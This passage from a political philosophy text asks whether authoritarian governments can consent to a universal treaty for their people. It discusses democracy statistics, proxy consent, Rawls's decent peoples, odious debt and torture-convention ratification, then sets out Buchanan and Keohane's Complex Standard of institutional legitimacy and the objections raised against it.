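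Both theories also give states a central place because people can hold their governments to account, but by Besson and Martí's count, people cannot do so in at least half of states. Besson and Martí suggest that cities with elected governments in those countries could sit alongside the national government in international organisations and speak for some of the people it does not represent.

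## What can an unelected or authoritarian government consent to for its people?

An elected government can cite the votes of some of its citizens. But by one leading measure, three in four people live under governments that did not come to power through free and fair elections. Whether humanity can authorise a universal treaty therefore depends largely on what those governments can agree to on behalf of the people they rule.

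### The world's people by type of government

The measure comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a University of Gothenburg project that collects ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Using its data, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025 in *Democracy Report 2026*. About 6 billion people, 74% of the world's population, lived in the autocracies and 2.2 billion in the democracies.

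Nord and colleagues call a country a democracy if its multiparty elections for the executive are free and fair and it has satisfactory suffrage, freedom of expression and freedom of association. They divide autocracies into two types. Closed autocracies, such as China, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, hold no multiparty elections for the executive and have 28% of the world's people. Electoral autocracies hold such elections, but without enough freedom to make them fair, and have 46%. They include countries as different as Russia, Singapore and Ukraine.

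*Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), by the American organisation Freedom House, rates the freedom people have in practice, not the form of government. It gives each country up to four points on each of 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties, then classes the country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The 88 Free countries contain 21% of the world's people, the 48 Partly Free countries 39% and the 59 Not Free countries 40%.

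India accounts for much of the difference between the two reports. It has more than 1.4 billion people. Freedom House rates it Partly Free, with 62 points out of 100, while Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral autocracy. Several other countries are close to V-Dem's dividing line, including Indonesia and Mexico on the autocratic side and Kenya and Nigeria on the democratic side. Allowing for errors in the data, Nord and colleagues put the number of autocracies between 84 and 105.

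An election does not by itself show that a government can consent for its people, because most modern authoritarian states hold elections. Freedom House reports that in Tanzania in 2025, the authorities excluded opposition candidates, political opponents disappeared, and violence against protesters killed at least 1,000 people before the incumbent president was declared the winner. Authoritarian governments often invite friendly foreign observers, whom researchers call "zombie monitors", to praise the vote.

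### How many people voted for a government that would ratify?

In the imaginary democracy of 40 million people, about 22% of the population voted for the governing party. If the same share held in every democracy on V-Dem's list, about 480 million people, or roughly 6% of humanity, would have voted for a government that ratified the share treaty. This estimate depends heavily on which countries count as democracies.

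| Countries included | Share of the world's people | Voted for the governing party, as a share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House's Free countries | 21% | 5% |
| V-Dem's democracies | 26% | 6% |
| V-Dem's democracies and India | 44% | 10% |
| Freedom House's Free and Partly Free countries | 60% | 13% |

These figures are rough because the 22% comes from an invented country. The share would be lower in countries with many children and often higher in countries with coalition governments. If the governing parties together won 55% of the vote instead of 45%, the 6% in the table would become 7%.

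The figures also change as countries are reclassified. Our World in Data, which uses the same classification, reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, partly because India is no longer classed as a democracy. The same calculation for 2016 would have given about 11% of humanity. Even if every adult in today's democracies had voted for the party in power, those voters would be only about a fifth of the world's people.

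The estimate leaves out everyone who voted for the ruling party in an electoral autocracy, although some of them sincerely support it. When the government has jailed the other candidates or closed the newspapers that might have reported on them, a vote is much weaker evidence of what a person would choose. In democracies, too, people who voted for the government may not have supported the treaty.

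### No legitimacy to transfer

*The Legitimacy of International Law* (van Rooyen, 2019) describes state consent as a form of proxy consent. Under English law, a woman can sign a "lasting power of attorney" that lets her brother manage her money and sign for her if she falls ill. Without her authorization, his signature would not count as hers, however sensible his decisions were.

No state has such a document from its citizens. Van Rooyen thinks a sufficiently democratic process can take its place, because voters authorise representatives to judge for them and need not instruct them on each decision. An unelected ruler has no such process either. Van Rooyen concludes that state consent may be enough to make international law legitimate when it comes from democracies, but not in general.

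Under some constitutions, a treaty has no effect at home until the legislature passes a law to implement it. Van Rooyen notes that the treaty's rules then get their legitimacy from domestic lawmaking, so the state's international consent matters less. This safeguard offers little protection in an autocracy, where whoever ratifies the treaty usually controls the legislature too.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that many of the states whose consent the Pedigree View relies on are illegitimate because they are undemocratic and systematically violate their own citizens' human rights. Their consent cannot transfer legitimacy because "there is no legitimacy to transfer". In Buchanan and Keohane's view, anyone who holds that every state's consent confers legitimacy, whatever the state is like, has returned to an idea of international order that makes no moral demands on states.

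Buchanan and Keohane ask why the consent of every state should be necessary at all. The usual answer is that it protects weak states from strong ones, so it is useful to pretend that every state is a moral agent worthy of respect. Buchanan and Keohane reply that nobody who takes human rights seriously can consistently accept this.

A defender of state consent can admit that tyrannies deserve no respect as such, and still propose that everyone treat an institution as legitimate only if all states consent, because this rule protects vulnerable people in poor countries. Buchanan and Keohane think this protection does not justify giving tyrannies a veto over the legitimacy of even the most valuable institution. They add that weak states are a majority in international organisations and generally have less to fear from powerful states inside an organisation than from powerful states acting on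 their own.

The point about the veto is hard to answer. A dictator whose ratification was the last one needed could ask for money, weapons or silence about his prisons in return. The claim about weak states is less certain, because a majority helps them only in organisations that decide by vote. They had no majority in the trade negotiations that rich countries dominated, and an organisation's rules can preserve a bad bargain for decades. This gives some support to letting states refuse to be bound, as Christiano does for democracies, but it does not make a tyrant's agreement better evidence of what his people want.

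Buchanan and Keohane direct their objection at states that are both undemocratic and abusive, so it does not cover an unelected government that respects its people's basic rights. Besson and Martí would reject that government's claim to represent its people too. They consider such a claim unwarranted for any non-democratic state because the people have no ultimate, effective control over what it does. Subjects who cannot remove their monarch lack that control even if he is kind.

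### Peoples who are consulted without elections

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls argued that liberal democracies should accept some non-liberal societies, which he called "decent" peoples, as equal members of international society. A decent people has no aggressive aims. Its legal system protects basic human rights, including subsistence and freedom from slavery, and its judges and officials sincerely believe that the law serves a common idea of justice.

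A decent people also consults its members, through what Rawls called a "decent consultation hierarchy". Each person belongs to a group, such as a religious community, a profession or a region, and a body that includes some of the group's members represents it. People may dissent, and officials must listen and reply seriously, explaining how their decision serves the common good. Rawls's example is Kazanistan, the imaginary country that Song uses in his argument against Beitz.

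The requirement to consult excludes many mild autocracies. Rawls used the term "benevolent absolutism" for a society that respects human rights but gives its people no meaningful role in political decisions, and he did not count such a society as well ordered.

Under Rawls's principles, peoples must keep their treaties, and a decent people's treaty deserves the same respect as a liberal one's. Suppose the government of Kazanistan, Rawls's imaginary decent people, spent two years consulting its consultative bodies on the share treaty. The farmers' body objected that the human share was too small, and the government published a reply and obtained a change in the text. Suppose also that a neighbouring democracy's parliament approved the same treaty in an afternoon, when hardly any voters had heard of it. Kazanistan's ratification would arguably reflect its people's considered opinions better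 than the democracy's would.

A farmer in Rawls's Kazanistan still has less say than a voter who lost an election. She can object and receive an answer, but she can't help to remove the officials if the answer is bad. Consultation gives her no share in the decision, so it is weak evidence that she authorised the result. Rawls wanted to know which societies liberal peoples should tolerate and cooperate with, not whether she had authorised it. A decent people can deserve toleration and cooperation even if some of its members never authorised their rulers.

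It is also hard to say which of today's 92 autocracies would meet Rawls's standard. Most of them restrict the press and punish opponents, and a government that does so will not hear the dissent that he requires officials to answer.

### Acceptance without a vote

A government's claim to consent for its people might rest on their attitudes rather than its institutions. If most citizens of an autocracy willingly accept their government, it may seem pedantic to object that they have never voted for it. Walzer asked outsiders to presume a "fit" between a people and its state, which means assuming something like this acceptance. Surveys offer a way to check whether it exists.

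Reported satisfaction with authoritarian governments is often high. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports on eight surveys in China between 2003 and 2016, based on in-person interviews with more than 31,000 people. In 2016, 93% were satisfied with the central government, but only about 70% with their township officials. The gap suggests that respondents were not simply praising everyone in authority, though criticising a local official is also safer than criticising the national leadership.

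Fear can distort answers to such surveys, but researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. They might show one group the names of three politicians and ask each person how many they support, without asking which ones. A second group sees the same three names plus the president's. If people in the first group support 1.2 politicians on average and those in the second support 2.0, about 80% of people support the president, and no individual has revealed an opinion of him.

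Frye and colleagues (2017) used list experiments in Russia for *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*. In early 2015 they estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten percentage points of what people said when asked directly, and concluded that his ratings were largely genuine. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found a larger gap in China. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, they report support for the Communist Party above 90% with direct questions and between 50% and 70% with list experiments. They regard the lower range as an upper limit, since some people may hide their views even in a list experiment.

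Some authoritarian governments do have wide support. But a survey records people's opinion of their government at one moment, and that opinion can depend on what the government allows them to know. A Russian who approved of Putin in 2015 did not thereby authorise everything he would do in 2022, and she had no safe way to withdraw her approval if she changed her mind.

A survey about the share treaty itself would be more relevant. If people in an autocracy had heard both sides of the argument and 80% of them supported the treaty in a well-designed list experiment, that would be good evidence that most of them favoured it, and better evidence than an election in which nobody mentioned the treaty. But the survey would not give them power over the decision, because the government could ignore a result it disliked.

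### Dealing with whoever governs

There is a strong practical case for accepting authoritarian governments as treaty partners. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Nikita Khrushchev had no electoral mandate, but he controlled the Soviet bombs. Waiting for a freely elected leader in Moscow would have taken almost thirty years, while fallout from the tests continued to reach children in all three countries.

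The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit defended such agreements within limits in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). He thought people may often give up some justice for peace, but should not make a "rotten compromise", an agreement that establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one of systematic cruelty and humiliation.

The argument from peace supports the legal rule that whoever has effective control may act for the state, because that person can carry out or break the agreement whether or not the population chose him. Khrushchev's agreement was valuable because he could stop Soviet nuclear tests, and it would have been just as valuable if every Soviet citizen had opposed him. A treaty that requires states to refrain from something needs the agreement of those who could do it, and for that purpose an autocrat is often a more reliable partner than a democracy about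 to change its government.

The share treaty would have to include dictators too, because a government that stayed outside could take what the others had reserved for digital minds. But Margalit's limit might matter if a dictator asked for a guarantee of his own position in exchange. Even if he didn't, the reason for including him would be that he could spoil the arrangement.

### The right to sell what belongs to a people

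The philosopher Thomas Pogge argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that the same legal rule does great harm when it lets rulers dispose of a country's wealth. He compared a gang that overpowers a warehouse's guards and sells the goods with a gang that overpowers an elected government and sells the country's oil. The buyer of the warehouse goods does not become their owner, and the police may take them back, but the buyer of the oil becomes its lawful owner everywhere in the world.

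Pogge calls a ruler's power to sell the country's natural resources the international resource privilege. The international borrowing privilege is the power to borrow money in the country's name, which obliges later governments to repay the debt. Together, these privileges let a ruler pay soldiers and police without needing his people's support, and they make seizing power more profitable. A new democracy may have to repay loans that the previous regime spent on repressing its citizens.

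Pogge claims that foreigners share moral responsibility because they uphold the rules under which they buy the oil and collect the debts. His causal claim, that resource wealth encourages coups and dictatorship, is more open to dispute. Many early statistical studies supported it, but *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on resources did not make a country more authoritarian. If that is right, the privileges may do less to create dictatorships than Pogge thought, but people living under a dictatorship still lose their country's oil.

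The philosopher Leif Wenar based a similar argument on the human rights covenants, which give peoples the right to dispose of their natural resources. In *Property Rights and the Resource Curse* (2008), he argued that a people's silence can count as permission for its government to sell those resources only if the people can find out about the sale, can stop it without suffering severe costs, and are not silent because of extreme manipulation. None of these conditions holds under the harshest regimes, so Wenar concludes that companies buying from them are buying stolen goods.

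These conditions do not require elections, so Kazanistan might satisfy them, and so might some real governments that V-Dem classes as autocracies. They are a minimum for treating people's silence as consent, and the share treaty would not meet them in any country where the press could not report its terms or a critic risked prison. The privileges matter for the treaty because a ruler who ratified it would be using a larger version of the same power, disposing of his people's claim to future resources, including those nobody has yet found or learned to use.

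### Could a successor disown the treaty?

Alexander Sack, a Russian-born jurist, gave the doctrine of "odious" debt its classic form in a 1927 treatise on state debts. He held that if a despotic government borrows money to strengthen itself and repress its people, and not for the needs of the state, the debt belongs to the regime personally and lapses when the regime falls. Later writers usually reduce the doctrine to three conditions: the population did not consent to the debt, it did not benefit from the money, and the lender knew both facts.

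Precedents are few and unclear. After the Spanish-American War of 1898, the United States refused to accept debts that Spain had charged to Cuba, partly because Spain had used the money to put down Cuban revolts. Lawyers also cite Taft's award in the Tinoco case, where the bank lost because it knew that its money was going to the Tinoco brothers. But no international court has clearly cancelled a debt on Sack's ground. South Africa's first democratic government went on repaying the apartheid regime's debts. After Saddam Hussein's fall, creditor governments cancelled 80% of what Iraq owed them on the ground that it could not pay.

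A similar rule for treaties would let a successor government withdraw from an obligation if its people had not consented to it, had not benefited from it, and the other parties had known this. In the share treaty, the first and third conditions would often be easy to prove, because the other governments would have known that their partner was a dictatorship, so the dispute would be about benefit. A successor would struggle to show that its people had gained nothing if the treaty had protected their food and land from faster competitors. It would have a better case if they had given up a share they could have kept.

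Jayachandran and Kremer (2006) describe a serious drawback of letting courts cancel a dictator's loans only after he has gone. Courts may also cancel legitimate loans out of sympathy with a poor country, and lenders who expect this will avoid poor democracies too. *Odious Debt* proposes that an international body should announce in advance that a regime is odious, so that anyone who lends to it afterwards knows that its successors need not repay.

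The same change would suit treaties. Before the share treaty opened for ratification, the conference could list the governments whose consent would bind only themselves, and require their successors to confirm or reject the obligation within a few years. This would be fairer to the other parties than a surprise withdrawal. However, the treaty would no longer be permanent, at least for those countries, and few conferences would agree on the list while the governments concerned were taking part.

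### Why dictatorships join the Convention against Torture

Authoritarian governments ratify many treaties, including some that seem to threaten their methods. The best-studied example is the 1984 UN Convention against Torture, which many governments that practise torture have joined. It obliges each party to prevent torture and to either prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on its territory.

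In *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), James Vreeland asked why dictatorships that torture more were also more likely to join the UN Convention Against Torture. Using ratings of torture by country and year, he compared dictatorships that allowed several parties with those that allowed one or none. The multiparty dictatorships tortured more and were more likely to join.

Vreeland's explanation starts with how much opposition a ruler allows. Few people dare to oppose a ruler who allows no parties, so his police torture fewer people. When a ruler allows some parties, more people go beyond the criticism he permits, and the police respond with torture. But the parties also have some influence and use it to press him for concessions, and joining a convention that nobody will enforce is an easy one to make.

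In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) suggest that some rulers who torture may join the convention to show opponents that they will fight hard to keep power. In their mathematical model, a ruler who joins and goes on torturing faces a greater risk of prosecution if he ever loses power. Only a ruler determined to stay in office would take that risk, so when he joins and then openly violates the convention, some opponents give up. The model predicts that heavy torturers will be more likely to join, and that they will stay in power longer and face less opposition. The data fitted these predictions when Hollyer and Rosendorff compared authoritarian governments that had joined with those that had not.

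Such comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of joining the convention from the kind of ruler who joins, since rulers who already felt secure had less to fear from prosecution. It is also doubtful that many rulers considered prosecution before October 1998, when British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London. Many autocracies had joined by then, and nobody had tested the convention in that way against a former head of state.

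Later research has questioned how bad the record is. Many earlier studies relied on ratings drawn from the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, Christopher Fariss (2014) argued that these organisations had become stricter over the years, looking harder for abuses and counting more acts as abuse. A country whose conduct stayed the same would therefore seem to get worse while more countries were joining the convention. After correcting for this, he found that states that had ratified the convention respected human rights more than others. His result weakens the general belief that ratification goes with worse behaviour, but it covers democracies as well, so it does not refute Vreeland's comparison between kinds of dictatorship.

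The effect also seems to depend on how secure a leader is in office. Conrad and Ritter (2013), in *Treaties, Tenure, and Torture*, found that the convention improved conditions where leaders were secure but made no difference where they were insecure. They suggest that an insecure ruler represses his opponents whatever the risk, while a secure one has more reason to avoid trouble in court. Beth Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, found the clearest improvements in countries with some experience of democracy, where citizens could use the treaty in campaigns and lawsuits, and little effect in stable autocracies.

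If Vreeland is right, a dictator's ratification may reflect some influence from his people, because political parties demanded it. On Hollyer and Rosendorff's explanation, he ratifies to threaten them. The UN records both kinds of ratification in the same way, so its list of treaty members cannot be used to tell them apart. In neither case did the population authorise the government to act for it.

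### Promises to a people and promises at its expense

A government's lack of authorisation from its people hardly matters for a treaty against torture. A kidnapper who promises the police that he will feed his captive has a duty to feed her, though she never asked him to negotiate for her. The promise restricts what he may do to her and takes nothing from her. But if he signs a document selling her house, the sale should have no effect, because he doesn't own the house.

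Ratification by an authoritarian government can be valuable when it protects the people under its rule. Chile ratified the Convention against Torture in September 1988, while Pinochet was in power. In March 1999 Britain's highest court held that he could not claim immunity from extradition to Spain for torture committed after December 1988, by which time Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the convention. The British government later sent him home because of ill health. Chileans had not authorised him to ratify treaties, but this one gave his victims a legal argument against him that they would otherwise have lacked.

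South Korea's 1965 settlement with Japan shows what can happen when a government bargains over its people's claims. President Park Chung-hee had taken power in a coup and then narrowly won an election, and in 1964 he imposed martial law to stop protests against the negotiations. Japan provided $300 million in grants and $200 million in loans. In return, the agreement declared all claims between the two countries and their nationals "settled completely and finally". Park's government spent most of the money on industry, and only a small part went to victims of Japanese rule, some of whom had been forced to work for Japanese companies.

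In 2018, long after South Korea had become a democracy, its Supreme Court allowed former forced labourers to claim damages from a Japanese steel company. The judges held that the agreement did not cover compensation for forced labour under an unlawful occupation, but they did not declare it void. Japan called the decision a breach of international law, and relations between the countries suffered for years. The dispute concerned a limited set of claims for past wrongs, and Park's government had at least used the money to build industries that later benefited many Koreans.

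Some treaties both guarantee people a minimum and give up their claims to anything more. The Court of Justice's test for Western Sahara partly addresses this problem by presuming a people's consent only if an agreement imposes no obligation on them and brings them a real benefit. By that standard, an autocrat could validly accept a guaranteed minimum for his people without asking them, because he would be taking on a duty towards them. He could not also give up whatever they might have claimed above the minimum.

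## What can make a treaty legitimate without everyone's consent?

No treaty has ever had the consent of everyone it affects. If authority could come only from consent, nobody would have a reason to respect a trade ruling or a fishing quota that they had not personally accepted, and governments could solve very few shared problems. Most philosophers who write about international institutions therefore look for another source of the right to rule. One of the most influential proposals is Buchanan and Keohane's Complex Standard.

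Suppose a treaty creates a Tuna Authority, which sets a yearly catch limit for each country's fleet. Ships that exceed the limit cannot sell their fish in any member state.

### What legitimacy judgements are for

Some rules only have to pick one of several equally good options. It does not matter whether a country's drivers keep left or right, as long as they all do the same. Once there is a rule, nearly everyone gains by following it. Buchanan and Keohane point out that no question of legitimacy arises about such a rule.

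With the Tuna Authority, by contrast, every country might agree that fleets will destroy the stock unless their catches are limited, and that any of several schemes would be better than none. But countries with large industrial fleets would want quotas in proportion to past catches, while island states would want larger quotas for countries whose waters the tuna swim through. If each country supported only the scheme it thought best, none would be adopted.

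Buchanan and Keohane argue that people use judgements of legitimacy to get past this kind of deadlock. People can agree that an institution is good enough to deserve support while disagreeing about which institution would be best. That support has to rest on moral reasons, partly because people care about fairness as well as results, and partly because moral commitments can survive a change in interests. A fleet owner who backed the Tuna Authority only for profit would abandon it once it stopped being profitable.

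This purpose explains why the standard for legitimacy has to be lower than the one for justice. People disagree too much about justice to use it as a common test. Even if they agreed, refusing to support unjust institutions would be self-defeating, because making the world more just requires institutions that work. But the standard for legitimacy can't be so low that every institution meets it, because then meeting it would give nobody a moral reason to support an institution.

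If an institution is legitimate, people should support it or at least not interfere with it, and they owe its officials a certain respect even while criticising them. Their criticism should aim at reform rather than abolition. An islander who thought the Tuna Authority legitimate but unfair would campaign for a better quota without obstructing its inspectors.

### Why not global democracy?

Buchanan and Keohane argue that institutions that make rules for the whole world need not be democratic to be legitimate, because the conditions for democracy do not exist at the global level and are unlikely to exist soon. On their view, the Tuna Authority could be legitimate without giving everyone it affects an equal say in running it, even though most people now expect a legitimate state to be democratic and might expect the same of a global institution.

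No political structure exists through which the world's people could control global institutions. Governments could build a federation out of existing states, but since many of those states are undemocratic, the federation would have no legitimacy to pass on to global institutions. The world also lacks a public that regularly discusses certain questions as its common business, and people do not generally agree that the world needs a common government. Besides elections, a democracy worth having needs a free press, active civic groups, and institutions that protect minorities and restrain officials.

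These reasons are mostly practical and would weaken if circumstances changed. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) argues from principle that people have a duty to live under common rules only if they cannot treat each other justly without them. Two neighbours who respect each other's property and keep the noise down do not have to run a joint household. Similarly, countries need common rules against invasion and cross-border pollution, but they may decide for themselves whether to join a common market. A world parliament with general powers would force countries into arrangements that justice does not require.

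Lefkowitz accepts that climate policy may be one of the very few subjects in which everyone on earth has a large and roughly equal stake. By his reasoning, the case for an equal say is strongest for problems like this, which no country can contain within its borders.

### Six demands on any standard

Having rejected state consent, democratic states' consent and global democracy as complete tests, Buchanan and Keohane set out what a better standard would have to do:

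- give people who disagree about justice a shared moral basis for supporting an institution
- demand less than justice, while still ruling out extremely unjust institutions
- treat the ongoing consent of democratic states as normally necessary but never sufficient
- promote the values behind democracy without requiring a global democracy
- allow for changes in an institution's methods and even its goals
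- deal with officials' wide discretion and with democracies' neglect of foreigners

Karlsson Schaffer (2010) remarks in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* that these demands seem tailored to the standard that later satisfies them. This is a fair criticism of the third and sixth demands, which restate what Buchanan and Keohane had already concluded about democratic consent. The first two have a firmer basis because they follow from the purpose of legitimacy judgements.

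The standard has three parts. The first is a presumption that democracies which respect their citizens' rights must continue to consent. A few can stay out by choice without discrediting an institution, as Switzerland stayed out of the United Nations until 2002. The second part is a set of substantive criteria, and the third is a set of requirements about information and criticism.

### Rights, benefits and integrity

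The first substantive criterion is minimal moral acceptability, which means that an institution must not persist in serious injustice. Buchanan and Keohane mainly have human rights violations in mind, and they understand human rights as protections for basic human interests against the usual threats. These interests stay the same even when the threats change. For example, everyone has always had an interest in physical safety, but only people who live under courts and police need a right to a fair trial. Since theorists disagree about the full list of rights, the criterion covers only the least controversial ones: physical security, freedom from slavery and forced labour, and subsistence.

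Violating a right is different from failing to promote it. If the Tuna Authority had a large budget surplus, critics might say it had to pay for clinics in poor fishing villages. Buchanan and Keohane use the term "duty dumping" for assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the money and nobody else is doing the job. Duty dumping also distracts people from working out who should share the cost.

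The second criterion, comparative benefit, requires an institution to provide something that people could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do significantly better, could be adopted without too much difficulty, and would respect basic rights. An institution does not have to be as efficient as possible, but steady failure to make obvious improvements suggests that the people in charge are incompetent or don't care about its purpose. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members included notorious human rights abusers and which Libya chaired in 2003. The UN replaced it with the Human Rights Council in 2006.

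The third criterion is institutional integrity. An institution fails it if there is a glaring gap between what it does and the procedures or main goals it claims to follow. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which ran from 1996 to 2003. The UN had imposed sanctions on Saddam Hussein's Iraq, and the programme let the government sell oil under supervision to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. It was meant to prevent malnutrition without relieving the pressure on the regime.

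Under the programme, Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods from 3,614 companies. An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, found that more than half of the companies had paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to the regime. At least one senior UN official also profited. Buchanan and Keohane think the worst finding was that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own accountability procedures.

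Oil-for-Food also shows that the criteria can conflict. Most Iraqis depended on the rations, so the programme brought them a large benefit that they could not easily have got elsewhere while the sanctions lasted. But someone who looked only at its accounts would have condemned it.

Buchanan and Keohane deal with such conflicts by treating the criteria as what Rawls called "counting principles". The more of them an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. No single criterion is necessary. An institution without integrity might still be legitimate if it protected basic human rights and every alternative was worse. But the criteria do not all carry the same weight, since an institution that abused human rights could not make up for it by gradually freeing trade.

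### Information and outside critics

Someone applying these criteria to the Tuna Authority needs to know how healthy the stock is, how the officials set quotas, and whether another scheme would work better. The officials know far more about this than she does. Even people who have the facts will disagree about what the Authority should do, for instance whether it should use quotas to reduce poverty. To address both problems, Buchanan and Keohane require legitimate institutions to supply reliable information and stay open to challenge. They call these qualities "epistemic virtues" because they concern knowledge.

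Buchanan and Keohane define accountability as standards, information about whether officials meet them, and the power to penalize those who do not. The World Bank, which lends to poorer countries for development, has traditionally had plenty of accountability in this sense, although critics often say that global institutions lack it. But the Bank answered mainly to the biggest donor countries, and had to act in line with their interests when those countries agreed. The people who lived with the results had no comparable power over it, and more accountability to the donors would not have changed that.

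An institution therefore needs the right kind of accountability, but people disagree about which kind that is. Buchanan and Keohane conclude that outsiders must be able to challenge the terms of accountability, which include the standards officials have to meet, who may judge them, and whose interests the judges should represent.

The World Bank later provided a partial example. In the 1980s it lent money for a huge dam on the Narmada river in India, which would displace more than 100,000 people. After years of protest, the Bank commissioned an independent review, which concluded in 1992 that staff had broken the Bank's resettlement policies. The following year the Bank set up an Inspection Panel to hear complaints from people who believe a project has harmed them. The panel can report that staff have broken the rules, but it cannot order compensation. Outside critics had helped give affected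 people a way to hold the Bank to account, though the donors kept most of the votes.

This kind of challenge requires more than published documents. Buchanan and Keohane say that the information must be affordable to obtain, organised so that people can understand it, and directed to those who are supposed to judge the institution, and that those people must want to use it. Their "broad transparency" also makes the information available to people who want to change the terms of accountability. Officials must also justify controversial policies in public and leave time for replies. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting a procedure from domestic administrative law in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before adopting it.

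Openness also provides indirect evidence about the other criteria. An outsider may be unable to tell whether the Tuna Authority's limits will save the stock, but can easily tell whether it refuses to release its data. Buchanan and Keohane compare such a refusal to that of a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic examine the car, in which case the buyer can reasonably assume the car is in bad condition.

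One advantage of outsiders is that nobody knows everything they have found out. One group might count fish landed in ports, another might track ships by satellite, and a journalist might have a copy of a suspicious contract. Officials cannot predict when someone will combine this evidence, so they have a reason to behave well all the time. This works only if such groups exist, which is why Buchanan and Keohane call their view of legitimacy "ecological". The same Authority, with the same rules, would be less legitimate if governments had silenced the campaigners and journalists.

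Openness can also make agreement less likely, because negotiators who bargain in public may take extreme positions to impress voters at home. Buchanan and Keohane still want a strong presumption in favour of openness, because public discussion can correct the harm openness does but not a decision the public doesn't know about.

### A provisional standard

Buchanan and Keohane offer the Complex Standard as a way to judge global institutions "for the time being", while the institutions are new and people are still working out what each should contribute to justice. They do not claim that it gives the necessary and sufficient conditions of legitimacy for all time, and they expect its moral requirements to rise as people become clearer about human rights and about which institution should do what.

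Buchanan and Keohane also designed the Complex Standard for institutions that do less than governments. The World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) issue rules and attach consequences to them, but do not claim a monopoly of legitimate force over a territory. Philosophers who write about states often assume that a legitimate authority may use coercion, may keep rivals out, and can impose a moral duty to obey every rule. Buchanan and Keohane think this idea of authority is too strong for global institutions. A body that could imprison people or seize their homes would be claiming this stronger authority, and would need more than the Complex Standard to justify it.

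### Benefits for whom?

Critics often complain that the standard makes legitimacy depend too much on useful results. Karlsson Schaffer traces this emphasis to Keohane's earlier work in international relations, which explains institutions by the benefits states get from cooperating. He thinks it leads Buchanan and Keohane to treat the dominance of powerful states as a defect in institutions that otherwise serve everybody, when powerful states often design institutions to serve themselves.

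He also asks who is supposed to benefit. An agreement to stop irregular migration might suit the governments of both rich and poor countries while making life worse for would-be migrants, and a different agreement might do the reverse. We can't use comparative benefit to choose between them until we decide whose benefits count and how much. Karlsson Schaffer illustrates this by inserting the word "states" into Buchanan and Keohane's summary of their argument wherever they don't specify who receives the goods. With that change, their argument becomes that an institution's value to states gives individuals a reason not to interfere with it.

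Suppose the Tuna Authority brings an island's government millions in licence fees, which ministers spend on themselves, while the village fishermen lose half their catch. It is hard to see why the government's gain should give the fishermen a reason to cooperate. Buchanan and Keohane could reply that the benefits must reach people, which would fit their general concern for individuals. They could add that an institution may not violate basic rights however useful it is, and that outside critics can expose arrangements that enrich only governments. These replies answer much of the complaint but leave open how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

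Karlsson Schaffer's other main objection is that Buchanan and Keohane treat political conflict as a lack of knowledge. They say that institutions should meet higher standards as people gain "greater clarity" about human rights. He replies that people often know exactly what they want and simply want different things. He also objects to basing the list of minimum rights on agreement among theorists who share one view of human rights. That weakness is easy to fix, because most states have accepted the same rights in treaties, and few people, if any, would publicly defend slavery.

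The objection is stronger when a decision has to be made. The Tuna Authority's critics may learn from open discussion exactly why industrial fleets got 70% of the catch, and still think it wrong. Someone then needs the power to overrule or punish the officials. Buchanan and Keohane do include sanctions in their definition of accountability, and suggest that campaign groups do the monitoring and national legislatures impose the penalties. This gives some power to people whose legislature is free and whose country matters to the institution. But most of the world's people live in autocracies, where legislatures rarely oppose the government.

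### One standard for every institution?

The political theorist Eva Erman argues in *A Function-Sensitive Approach to the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2020) that the right test of a body's legitimacy depends on what the body does. A body that makes binding law or sets the general aims of common life needs democratic authority. One that carries out decisions, or judges cases under them, may need expertise or impartiality more than democratic authority, provided that it works within democratically set limits.

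The Tuna Authority would do several of these things. Its biologists would estimate the stock, and they should not settle the number by vote. Its inspectors ought to treat every ship alike. But its council would distribute gains and losses when it decided whether industrial fleets or islanders would bear a cut in the catch, and the qualities that make a good biologist do not entitle anyone to make that choice. A single list of criteria can hide this difference, because the Authority might score well overall for good science and honest inspection even if the people most affected have no say in how gains and losses are distributed.

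Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge part of this. They note that institutions with a larger role in protecting human rights may deserve stricter judgement, but they wanted a standard general enough to apply to all institutions.

Buchanan later moved in a similar direction. His Metacoordination View, set out in *Institutional Legitimacy* (2018), treats judgements of legitimacy as a social practice with a practical purpose. Institutions help people coordinate, but people first have to coordinate on which institutions to support. They do this by converging on public standards that an institution must meet to deserve support. These standards can vary with the kind of institution and what people need from it. They may include how it began, whether it delivers what it promises, and whether it treats people fairly.

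On this view, calling an institution legitimate mainly means that it deserves support that does not depend only on fear or self-interest. The view fits the variety of global institutions better than a fixed list of standards does. Its weakness is that people might converge on a bad standard, as they did when they accepted hereditary rule for centuries. Buchanan's reply has to be that the practice of judging legitimacy aims at support for good moral reasons, so agreement alone does not make a standard sound. Either way, legitimacy depends on whether people have reason to support the institution, and they can have that reason without having authorised it.

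### Does openness make up for having no vote?

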